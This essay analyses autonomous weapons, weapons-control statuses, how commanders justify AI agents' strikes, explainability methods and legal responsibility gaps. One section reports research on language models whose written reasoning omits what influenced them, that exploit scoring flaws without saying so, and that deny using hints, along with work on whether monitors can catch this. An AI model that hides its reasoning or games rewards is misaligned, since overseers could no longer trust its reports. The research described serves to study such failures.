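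Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in Blaze Media (2026) that weapons control statuses should also govern autonomous weapons. He would allow weapons tight or weapons free in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, with few civilian ships nearby, but would require weapons hold in central Tehran so that a human authorises each engagement. He thinks doctrine should reserve the most permissive status for places where targets are easy to tell apart.

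The proposal helps the people around the agent. A platoon leader who hears that the drones are on hold can use that information immediately, even if she knows nothing about their training. The status also makes clear who is accountable. Thibeau says that a commander who sets weapons free for an autonomous system is as responsible for the consequences as she would be with human crews.

But the statuses rely on identification, and a learned agent may identify ships wrongly. Suppose an area contains 60 hostile ships, ten friendly ones and 30 civilian ones. The agent correctly identifies 54 of the hostile ships and nine of the friendly ones, and mistakes one civilian ship for a hostile one. Under weapons tight, it attacks 54 hostile ships and one civilian ship. Under weapons free, taken literally, it attacks all 60 hostile ships, one friendly ship and all 30 civilian ships.

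Human crews don't apply a "weapons free" order so literally, because they know that the law still protects a ferry. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. A programmer would have to add these legal limits to the agent's instructions. She should also reconsider the exception for self-defence under "weapons hold". It makes sense for a soldier whose life is at risk, but an uncrewed drone should not kill someone in a crowded street merely to avoid being destroyed.

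Thibeau answers people who distrust commanders with this power by arguing that the public already trusts them to set the same statuses for human forces. That is a fair point about who should decide, but a weaker reason to expect the same results. A commander knows from years of shared training how her crews interpret "tight", and she may have no comparable knowledge of an agent. Political pressure can also loosen the limits. At the March briefing on Iran, Hegseth praised a campaign with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement".

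### Surrendering soldiers and passing children

A commander can put a hospital on a no-strike list because she knows where it is, but she can't list a soldier who will surrender ten minutes after the launch or a child who will cross the road behind him. The law forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, even if he was a lawful target a moment earlier, but limits on area, time and target type that were set before the launch won't change to protect him.

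The commander could order the drones to spare anyone who surrenders, but the drones would then have to recognise surrender. Some soldiers wave a white cloth, others are too badly wounded to lift their arms, and a few may pretend to surrender in order to attack. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

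Defenders of limits set in advance can answer that artillery and mines raise the same problem. Nobody can call back a shell once it has been fired, and a buried mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Armies have long used both, and the law allows artillery even though someone might surrender while a shell is falling.

The comparison with artillery is helpful, but it weakens the longer a drone hunts for targets. Suppose a civilian wanders into a target area once every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives during a shell's 40-second flight is about half of 1%. If a drone hunts in the same area for 30 minutes, the chance is about 22%. The person who launches the drone is therefore relying on a forecast, rather than on a recent look at the target as a gunner does.

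Unlike a shell, however, a drone can look before it strikes, so even one that recognised only 60% of surrenders would spare some people whom a shell would have killed. Whether this makes the drone better depends on what the force would have used instead. At the bridge, the rules of engagement forbade fire into the village unless fire came from it. If none did, the lawful alternative was not to attack the village, so the drones endangered the people there without replacing a more dangerous weapon.

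Mines are the closer comparison, because they too wait for someone to arrive, but they are a poor precedent for defending autonomous weapons. Most states joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines that a person sets off by approaching or touching them. The treaty does not ban a charge that a soldier detonates while watching the target, so the states that joined treated a human decision at the moment of the explosion as an important difference. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left, so support for the rule has weakened.

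In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue for judgement on the spot. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

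Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour. He thinks software can only calculate probabilities from patterns, and that more data won't turn this into judgement.

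The firefight is weak support for that conclusion, because an experienced officer was present with every advantage and still made the wrong decision. An agent with the same intercepts and reports might have done no better, but the case doesn't show that it would have done worse. Ramos's claim about a permanent limit on AI also goes beyond the evidence, since nobody yet knows how well future systems will interpret a street scene.

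His example of the child is more persuasive because a soldier has options besides shooting and ignoring the child. He can shout, move to see the child's hands, or wait. Waiting may get him killed, which is one reason frightened soldiers shoot too early. A drone could wait at much lower risk, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. A commander who uses a drone among civilians can therefore demand more restraint from it than she could fairly ask of a soldier. For example, she can order it to hold fire whenever the link is down or the scene is unclear.

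Ramos and Thibeau disagree less than they seem to. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, and Thibeau wants a human to authorise every engagement in a crowded city. The harder cases fall between these, such as a river crossing with a village on one bank. The company commander could have set her drones to weapons tight east of the road and weapons hold to the west. Once the jamming began, nobody could have authorised a strike in the west, so the drones would not have attacked the farm truck, but they also would not have attacked a mortar crew behind the village.

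## What must a commander be able to say to justify an agent's action?

If a drone attacks a farm truck during a river crossing, an investigator could ask the company commander why the drone attacked, why she relied on it, and whether the attack was lawful and tactically sound. People who demand "explainable" AI often treat these as one question, but each needs different evidence. Engineers can explain the drone's behaviour from its logs. Only the commander can say what she knew and why she thought it was enough. Lawyers and experienced officers can judge the attack against the law, the orders and the situation.

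A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Engineers might prove that the drone attacked because the truck's exhaust pipe looked like a mortar tube. That would fully explain the decision, but the decision would still be bad. A commander may have excellent reasons to rely on an agent that then makes a very rare mistake. An agent may also hit a lawful target by luck after a commander launches it without reading its test results.

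### The reasonable commander

The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available to her when she decided. The best-known source of this principle is the Hostages case, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. His troops removed the population of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports because, he said, he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as the Germans had expected.

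The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reports the judgment on Rendulic. He knew that the Soviets had two or three land routes and enough ships to land behind him. He had lost about half his strength when Germany recalled his four best divisions, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The rules of war allowed him to destroy property only if military necessity urgently required it. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might not have been necessary. But they asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on the conditions as they appeared to him. They acquitted him on this charge and convicted him of other crimes.

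Honesty alone would be a weak test, since a commander can honestly believe any output a machine gives her. Nobuo Hayashi writes in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) that the law now requires a mistake to be objectively reasonable as well as honest. A mistake does not meet this standard if the attacker made it by failing to check the accuracy of available information.

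Hayashi also reports serious doubts about the acquittal. Documents from the time suggest that Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region, which the Nazi civil administration wanted for political reasons. The prosecutors never asked why he had not varied the destruction according to the threat in each area, and the judges accepted his account at face value. A record of what he knew each day would have helped to test that account, and logs could provide such a record for a commander who uses learned agents. They would help protect her from being judged in hindsight and make it harder for her to invent a better reason afterwards.

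The same tribunal held that a commanding general in occupied territory could not plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters, and that he had to demand fuller ones if they were plainly inadequate. A company commander in the middle of a river has fewer duties and much less time. Still, if the engineers had sent her a warning that the drones behaved strangely under jamming, she would find it hard to justify not reading it.

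A later case applied a similar standard to attacks that harm civilians. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected if they made reasonable use of the information available.

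A fortunate outcome doesn't excuse a bad decision, because the test concerns what an attacker could expect. In one ICTY case, half the victims of a shelling attack were soldiers, but the judges still found the attack unlawful because the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive when the attackers planned it. The tribunal also held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness but not negligence, so a commander who can't justify an attack hasn't necessarily committed that crime.

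Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders and others who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" beforehand that the target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the situation. A crew with 50 seconds before a missile arrives can verify less than a staff with an afternoon. Algeria's declaration on joining the protocol refers to the circumstances and to the information and means available at the time.

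When a force uses decision-support software, it has to do some of the verification long before anyone sees a target. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into stages. First, lawyers decide what class of people or objects the force may attack. Someone then chooses the method and features for sorting individuals into that class. The software classifies a particular person, and the force identifies and finds that person. Wolf argues that attackers must take precautions at every stage.

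Suppose a force uses phone contacts to identify members of an armed group. A doctor who treats the group's wounded may call the same numbers as a fighter. An analyst who checks only that the doctor's phone is in the building will confirm where he is, but not whether he is a fighter. The faulty decision was to rely on phone contacts, and the people who made it should be able to justify it.

### Is "the system recommended it" enough?

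A commander can't meet the test just by saying "the system recommended it", any more than by saying "a scout told me". Both answers only identify the source of her information. An investigator will also want to know how reliable the source was, what it had observed and whether anyone had contradicted it.

In the Hostages judgment, as reported by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the tribunal held that an order doesn't make a murder lawful. An order protects a subordinate only if he did not know it was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. A software recommendation is a weaker excuse than an order, because the commander has no duty to obey it.

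A recommendation can still be an important part of a justification. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* discusses the "appropriate care" that an international political declaration asks of commanders who use AI. It takes this to mean decisions informed by the system's function, their training on it, their knowledge of the target and surroundings, and the law. For a recommended strike, a reasonable commander with time to check would want to know:

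- whether testers had tried the system in similar conditions;
- what evidence the recommendation rests on, and how old it is;
- whether any other source confirms or contradicts it;
- who else is near the target;
- what she would lose by waiting.

A commander may truthfully say that two sources agreed on a target, but the second source adds little if it is not independent of the first. Suppose a system flags 100 vehicles as hostile, and 20 of them are civilian. A patrol with its own view of the road confirms 90% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly confirms 10% of the civilian ones. That leaves 72 hostile vehicles and two civilian ones, so about 97% of the confirmed targets are hostile. If the second source is instead another program looking at the same blurred picture, it might also confirm 90% of the hostile vehicles but wrongly confirm 80% of the civilian ones. Then 72 hostile vehicles and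 16 civilian ones are confirmed, so about 82% of the confirmed targets are hostile, compared with 80% before the check.

Speed makes such checks harder. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that using AI to speed up targeting could encourage over-reliance on unverified outputs. Responding to an enemy missile is a much better reason for haste than meeting a strike quota. If staff have no time to check because their own headquarters set a quota of 200 strikes a day, the headquarters has to justify that number.

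A commander may sometimes have to explain why she didn't use the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes the argument that these tools can help forces comply with the law of war by analysing more information faster. If a tool would have shown within ten seconds that a school stood beside the target, a commander who left it off out of personal dislike has hardly done everything feasible.

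### What technical explanations can show

Engineers have several ways to investigate why an agent acted. These methods can give a commander better reasons to rely on the agent before an operation and better evidence afterwards, but they cannot show whether she was right to rely on it.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the agent's output. In a common version, software calculates how much the score for "hostile vehicle" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most influential pixels. If the colour covers the snow beside a truck instead of the truck, the engineers have reason to investigate. A map centred on the truck is less informative, because the agent may have reacted to a machine gun on the roof or to a ladder.

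In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned numbers in image classifiers with random ones, and certain methods still produced nearly the same saliency maps. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture, so they could not have explained what the network had learned.

A stand-in model is a simpler program that engineers train to copy the agent's decisions, such as a decision tree with rules like "if the vehicle is closer than 150 metres and approaching, fire". People can read the tree, but it is only useful where it matches the agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and fires in 20 of them. A tree that never fires would match 98% of those decisions but would be useless to anyone investigating a shooting.

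A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, such as "the agent would not have fired if the vehicle had been travelling below 55 kilometres an hour". Engineers find these by changing the input and running the policy again. This is often the most useful method for an inquiry because others can repeat the test. But a decision usually has many counterfactuals. The agent might also have held fire if the vehicle had been red, and a report that mentioned only speed would make the agent's behaviour look more sensible than it was.

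To replay an event, engineers restore the exact version of the policy, feed it the recorded observations and check that it acts as it did before. They can then change one input at a time to see whether the action changes. If the policy has a random element, they need many runs to estimate how likely each action was. Replay depends on complete records, and it explains behaviour only in terms of the inputs that engineers think to change.

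In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict what a system will do. They had 124 people without AI expertise watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

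In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) tested five methods of explaining a model's behavior, using text and tabular data. They found clear evidence in very few cases that the explanations helped people predict what the model would do. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations had helped. An officer who says that a display made the agent clear to her may therefore be no better at predicting it. To find out, testers would have to ask her what the agent will do next and count her correct answers.

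People find an agent's faults more reliably when they follow a structured review. Armies hold after-action reviews, in which soldiers compare what they planned with what happened, work out why, and agree what to change. Researchers have adapted this for AI by having people go through an agent's decisions step by step and write down what they expected and what they saw. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Roli Khanna and colleagues report that people who used the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault in an agent as people who did not.

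These experiments used games and ordinary classification tasks, so they can't show how well a tired officer would predict what an armed drone will do. They do suggest that a force should spend less effort on visual explanations such as saliency maps and more on having soldiers review recorded missions. A commander who had watched her drones make 50 decisions under jamming, and had learned to predict most of those decisions, would have a much better reason to rely on the drones than one who had seen 50 saliency maps.

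### When the agent explains itself

A language-model agent can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Experiments since 2025 have shown that this reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, so it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it.

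They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is worrying because military agents trained in simulators may learn to exploit similar flaws.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked, for example, whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers reversed. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These rates vary with the model and the task, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

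Asking the model directly may not help. William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extends the hint experiment and finds that models may deny using a hint even when they are asked about it and were allowed to use it.

These results mean that an agent's failure to mention a reason is only weak evidence that it didn't act on that reason. Suppose investigators think there is a 40% chance that an agent chose its target because of a vehicle's colour. If the agent would mention such a reason only 25% of the time, its failure to mention colour lowers the chance from 40% to 33%. A mention of colour is much stronger evidence, because the agent is unlikely to mention colour unless it played some part. Investigators should therefore use the written reasoning to find leads, but not to rule anything out.

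An agent's written reasoning is more useful when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor on such tasks. A long calculation of fuel and distance may therefore show how an agent reached its route, while a two-line reason for calling a truck hostile probably shows much less about how it reached that judgment.

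Hill and Blair compare a model's after-the-fact explanation to a parent's story about Santa Claus, a satisfying but untrue explanation for the presents. They prefer cross-checks between independent systems, but these can't show that an attack is lawful either. Three systems may report the same location for a vehicle without any of them having checked who is inside.

### The convoy

An invented case shows how these kinds of evidence fit together. A captain is taking eight fuel trucks to a brigade. A learned agent controls the two armed uncrewed vehicles escorting them, and it can change the route and fire. The captain can veto its actions and has set the escort to weapons tight, so it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Local procedure requires the escort to signal to an approaching vehicle, give the driver time to stop, and fire only if the vehicle still appears to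 be attacking.

Before he left, the captain knew that:

- the escort had completed 240 trials on paved roads and 12 on dirt tracks without firing wrongly;
- a white pickup had carried a bomb into another convoy that week;
- it was market day, so farmers would be driving on the tracks.

The engineers had also sent his headquarters a notice that dust could make the agent overestimate speed. It is unclear whether anyone passed it on to him.

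On the way, the agent leaves the main road and takes the convoy down a dirt track. Eight minutes later a white pickup comes out of a side lane. The escort stops and fires, killing the driver. Investigators recover this log:

| Time | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| 14:10:05 | Patrol reports disturbed ground at a culvert on the main road. Agent proposes a detour |
| 14:10:20 | Captain accepts the detour |
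| 14:18:31 | Agent detects a pickup 310 metres away. Hostile score 31% |
| 14:18:40 | Dust on the camera. Estimated speed 74 km/h. Hostile score 86%, shown to the captain |
| 14:18:42 | Escort flashes its warning light |
| 14:18:45 | Escort fires |

A language model in the escort adds the summary "Vehicle displayed hostile intent and ignored warning." The investigators test this summary because it sounds like a justification.

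The time the pickup took to pass two fence posts in the video puts its speed at 45 km/h, not the 74 km/h the agent estimated. When the escort fired, the pickup was about 135 metres away and would have needed 11 seconds to arrive, while the agent's estimate implied less than seven. A driver at 45 km/h might take a second and a half to react and two and a half more to stop on a dirt track. The pickup's driver had three seconds between the warning and the shot, so he could not have stopped in time even if he had braked as hard as possible.

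The engineers then replay the event. The policy fires in 97 of 100 runs with the recorded inputs, but in four when they correct the speed to 45 km/h. Changing the pickup's colour makes almost no difference. This is good evidence that the wrong speed caused the shot, although speed was absent from the agent's summary.

The captain's own statements still have to be judged separately:

| Statement | Would it stand up? |
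|---|---|
| "I took the detour because a patrol reported a possible mine." | Yes. The report reached him before he decided |
| "The agent identified the pickup as hostile." | True, but it doesn't show that he was right to rely on the agent there |
| "It had never fired wrongly in 240 trials." | Relevant to the main road. The 12 trials on tracks can't rule out an error rate of one in five |
| "A white pickup had carried a bomb that week." | A good reason for caution, but a weak reason to fire on market day |
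| "The driver ignored the warning." | No. He had no time to obey it |
| "Nobody could have checked in five seconds." | Probably true of the veto, but he had eight minutes to change the escort's orders |
| "I didn't know that dust affected the speed estimate." | Weak if the notice reached him, and stronger if his headquarters failed to pass it on |

The captain can therefore justify the detour, but probably not leaving the escort free to fire while on a dusty track. He could have set it to weapons hold there and required his approval for each shot. That might have exposed the trucks to a real bomber, so he would have needed to weigh that risk and perhaps reduce it by having a soldier with a machine gun watch the side lanes.

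A human gunner who had misjudged the pickup's speed through the dust might have honestly and reasonably believed that it was attacking. The agent has no such belief to assess, so an inquiry has to look at what the captain and others believed when they allowed the agent to fire in those conditions. Whom the law should punish is a separate question.

If the pickup had been carrying a bomb, the captain's decision would have looked much better in the newspapers, but he would have had no better reason for it. The speed would still have been wrong, and the next farmer to drive out of a lane would still be in danger. An inquiry that opens only after civilians die will miss such cases, so units should review some successful engagements too.

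A commander can't justify an agent's action without a log. The log has to record the software version, the raw sensor data, the actions the agent considered and how it scored them, and any orders it received. It must also record what the commander's display showed, because the commander may not have had access to all the information the agent had, though it can't show whether the commander was looking at the display.

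Devitt, whose advance control directive sets an agent's limits before launch, suggests that a platform's logbook could compress uneventful periods and highlight changes or ambiguity. This would make the log of a 60-day patrol readable. The full data should still be kept where possible, because the quiet stretches may matter later. In the convoy, nothing seemed to happen between 14:10 and 14:18, but the captain could have changed the orders during those minutes. An escort may also burn with its data aboard, so if it has a link, it should send a short record whenever it fires.

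### Doctrine as a reason

The captain's detour is easy to defend partly because any convoy commander would have learned to do the same. Under doctrine, drivers should avoid a suspected mine if they have another route. An inquiry into what a reasonable commander would have done can start from what the force teaches its commanders. The truck drivers also knew what to expect after the turn.

The shot is harder to defend because the escort rushed the warning that local procedure required. The captain would need a reason for rushing it, such as a vehicle so close that waiting would have been suicidal, but the video shows that the vehicle was not that close.

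Following doctrine isn't a complete defence, because the written procedure may be wrong or may not suit the situation, and no manual can authorise an unlawful attack. Departing from doctrine isn't unlawful in itself, but a commander who approves a novel tactic can't point to other people's experience to support it, so she has to make more of the argument herself.

Suppose the agent had moved one escort vehicle away from the trucks and hidden it behind a barn 800 metres ahead, because this tactic had beaten ambushes in the simulator. If bandits then attacked the unguarded end of the convoy, the captain would have to explain why he expected the tactic to work outside the simulator, why the ordinary formation was not good enough, and whether the drivers knew that half their escort had gone. He might have good answers if, for example, he had rehearsed the move with the drivers, tried it against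 soldiers playing the enemy, and written down before leaving why the usual formation seemed more dangerous on that road. If he could say only that the agent had scored well, the inquiry would not learn whether those scores applied to his convoy.

This gives cautious officers a reason to reject good new tactics, because a failure is easier to explain when they followed doctrine. Armed forces can reduce that incentive by judging an officer on the evidence she had and by recording that an experiment was reasonable even if it failed. The Rendulic principle also helps, because it protects an officer whose reasonable decision turns out badly.

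### Will officers lose their judgement?

A commander can give good reasons only if she knows how to form them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue that opaque advice may gradually take this ability away. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by deliberating and acting, much as they become brave by doing brave things.

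On this view, officers who keep accepting a machine's answers also form a habit, and may stop noticing, for example, that a road is unusually busy because it is market day. Ringquist and Thompson call this moral deskilling and think it could happen even if the software makes better decisions than the officers would. A staff could then get better results this year but be less able to cope when the enemy jams the network next year. Pfaff similarly says that cognitive skills may decay with disuse and be hard to recover when people need them again.

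Ringquist and Thompson report no measurements of officers' judgement, and some of the best evidence for deskilling comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Spotting a growth is a different skill from deciding whether to fire near a village, but both depend on noticing things, and practice matters for both.

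However, officers have always taken advice they couldn't check in detail. A brigade commander does not repeat her artillery officers' calculations or interview every informant. Delegating this work can leave her more time for decisions that require moral judgement. Ringquist and Thompson partly agree. They want armies to use AI and say that people who routinely ignore helpful tools may lack prudence.

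Software could even give officers more practice at making serious decisions about civilian lives. An officer may face only a few of these in her career, and she can't practise them in a real village. A simulator could give her 50 in a month, and an instructor could ask her to defend each one. But this only works if she decides before she sees the agent's answer, because otherwise she will get little practice at deciding.

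There is also some evidence that leaders don't simply defer to AI. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. They see this as a drawback, because the enemy may not wait. The hesitation is reassuring about officers' judgement, but people who question a new tool in an exercise may stop doing so after three years of daily use.

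Ringquist and Thompson recommend teaching staff work both with and without AI, and training officers against overreliance. To check whether this works, forces could have the same officers solve a planning problem without software each year, and have examiners grade their reasons without knowing which year they were written. Falling grades would also matter legally, because courts and inquiries judge what a reasonable commander would do partly by how trained officers behave. If most officers stopped checking recommendations, failing to check might begin to look reasonable.

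## Who answers when an agent does what nobody ordered?

The company commander at the bridge may have had good reasons to launch her drones, but they killed two people beside a farm truck. She did not order that attack, and neither did the engineers who trained the drones or the official who approved them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap if no human can fairly be blamed for the harm. Whether the gap is real depends on what fairness requires, and a court, a disciplinary board and a bereaved family may each need a different answer.

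### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that a person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can change that behaviour. The maker of a programmed machine usually meets both conditions. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict it. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns to cut waiting times and one day strands an executive on a high floor. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

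In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A force may fight only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to our enemies.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer if they disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong targets, because they don't control its later choices. He compares them to the parents of grown children.
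3. The commander can't fairly answer, because her orders do not determine which target the machine chooses.
4. The machine can't answer, because holding something responsible involves being able to punish it, and a machine can't suffer.
5. No other candidates remain, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

The claim about the machine seems safe for now. Deleting a drone's policy may protect the next village, but it doesn't punish anyone.

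The claims about the programmers and the commander depend on how unpredictable the agent is. Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning in use, and Sparrow about an aircraft whose choices are really its own. Sparrow accepted that people remain responsible for simpler weapons. The drones at the bridge have a frozen policy, which puts them somewhere between those machines and simpler weapons. Nobody could have predicted what they would do over that particular village, but testers could have measured how often they strayed under jamming.

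Sparrow also compares the machines he describes to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control them fully but are too immature to take the blame. The comparison may work against him, because most people would blame an officer more, not less, for giving a rifle to a child.

### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is that the commander answers for the risk she took by launching the drones. On this view, she can be fairly blamed without having controlled the particular strike. A driver who sets out with bad brakes doesn't choose whom he hits, but we still blame him. However, the reply covers only risks that the commander knew about or should have discovered. It also has an awkward consequence. Suppose 50 commanders launch the same drones with the same known 2% chance of a wrongful strike, and one commander's drones kill a family. All 50 took the same risk,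 so if commanders are blamed for the risk they take, the other 49 deserve as much blame as she does.

Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armed forces already divide responsibility along the chain of command. He rejects Sparrow's approach of ruling out each candidate in turn, which assumes that one of them would have to bear all the blame. If engineers, officials and commanders each answer for their own decisions, nobody needs to have controlled the whole sequence. But the total blame may be small even when the harm is great. If a hundred people died because five people each skipped a minor check, each of the five may deserve only a reprimand.

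Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. They argue that someone can take on responsibility by consent, without causing or controlling the harm. The idea is familiar, since politicians sometimes resign over failures they didn't cause. But resignation is a much lighter penalty than prison, and it would be unjust to imprison a general for a strike she could not have prevented merely because she had agreed in advance to be responsible.

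Sparrow's list of candidates may also be incomplete. Isaac Taylor argued in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021) that groups can bear responsibility too. A defence ministry has procedures for deciding what to buy and test, and it can change them after a mistake, so it makes sense to hold the ministry responsible even when no member did anything seriously wrong. But a ministry can't go to prison, and taxpayers would pay its fines. John Danaher (2016) predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a robot did but can find nobody who deserves it.

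In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's premise that a just war requires someone to blame for every wrongful death. Engineers build bridges to an accepted level of risk, and a bridge that meets the standard may still fail without anyone having done wrong. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for weapons if regulators set the accepted level of risk and distribute that risk fairly. Their argument is persuasive for passengers who benefit from a bridge, but less so for villagers who gain nothing from the drones and had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

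### Why command responsibility fits badly

Lawyers often turn first to command responsibility, which makes a commander criminally liable for failing to control her troops. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, states the rule for military commanders, and its drafters had human subordinates in mind.

| What Article 28 requires | With soldiers | With a learned agent |
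|---|---|---|
| Forces committed a crime under the statute | Soldiers shoot prisoners and know what they are doing | The agent has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime |
| The commander had effective control of those forces | She can give orders and enforce them | She can set limits, but jamming may end her control, and an agent is not a member of her forces |
| She knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to | Reports or earlier abuses warned her | Tests may give an error rate, but seldom warn of a particular strike |
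| She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or refer them to the authorities | She could have arrested the soldiers or reported them | She could have grounded the agent, but nobody could prosecute it |
| The crimes resulted from her failure to exercise proper control | Poor discipline let them happen | The cause may lie in training that ended before she received the agent |

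The most serious obstacle is that a commander can't be liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent somebody else's crime if nobody else committed one. The other elements are already hard to prove when the troops are human. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had misjudged what measures he could have taken from another country.

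The test for knowledge is met if a military commander should have known of the violation. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on Minab discussed below, gives a stricter test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the violation or "consciously disregarded" clear information about it.

Article 28 still applies to the people who use agents. Suppose an officer is deliberately sending drones to attack villagers. The drones are her weapons rather than her subordinates, so the crimes are hers, and her battalion commander may be liable for them if he learns what she is doing and does nothing.

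### Other legal routes

| Route | Who answers | What must be shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct liability under the Rome Statute | A person | Generally intent and knowledge | Prison |
| Recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it | A person | Conscious acceptance of an unjustified risk | Prison |
| Dereliction of duty in US military law | A service member | A duty she knew of, or should have, and at least negligently neglected | Court-martial |
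| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law | Reparation |
| Maker's liability | A company | Usually a defect or negligence that caused the harm | Damages |
| War torts (a proposal) | The state | Civilian harm in war | Compensation |

Direct liability is simple when the user means to do harm. Someone who launches drones to kill villagers commits a war crime, no matter how the drones choose among them. Mistakes are harder to prosecute. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge excludes even gross negligence.

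A recklessness standard would reach more cases. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese's example of someone who shells a town and takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. The attacker can be guilty even without wanting them to die. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted this view, but not all legal experts agree, and the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The dispute matters a great deal for learned agents because people who field a poorly tested agent seldom want it to kill civilians, but some of them will know that it might.

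Military discipline sets the lowest bar for holding an individual responsible. Under Article 92 of the US military code, prosecutors only have to prove that an officer neglected a duty, not that she meant to hit a civilian object. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge for a targeting error. But the charge generally doesn't apply to a civilian analyst in Washington or a company's engineers, and armed forces use discipline sparingly. In 2015 a US aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it didn't call the violations war crimes and brought no criminal charges. Kumar calls the disciplinary measures minimal.

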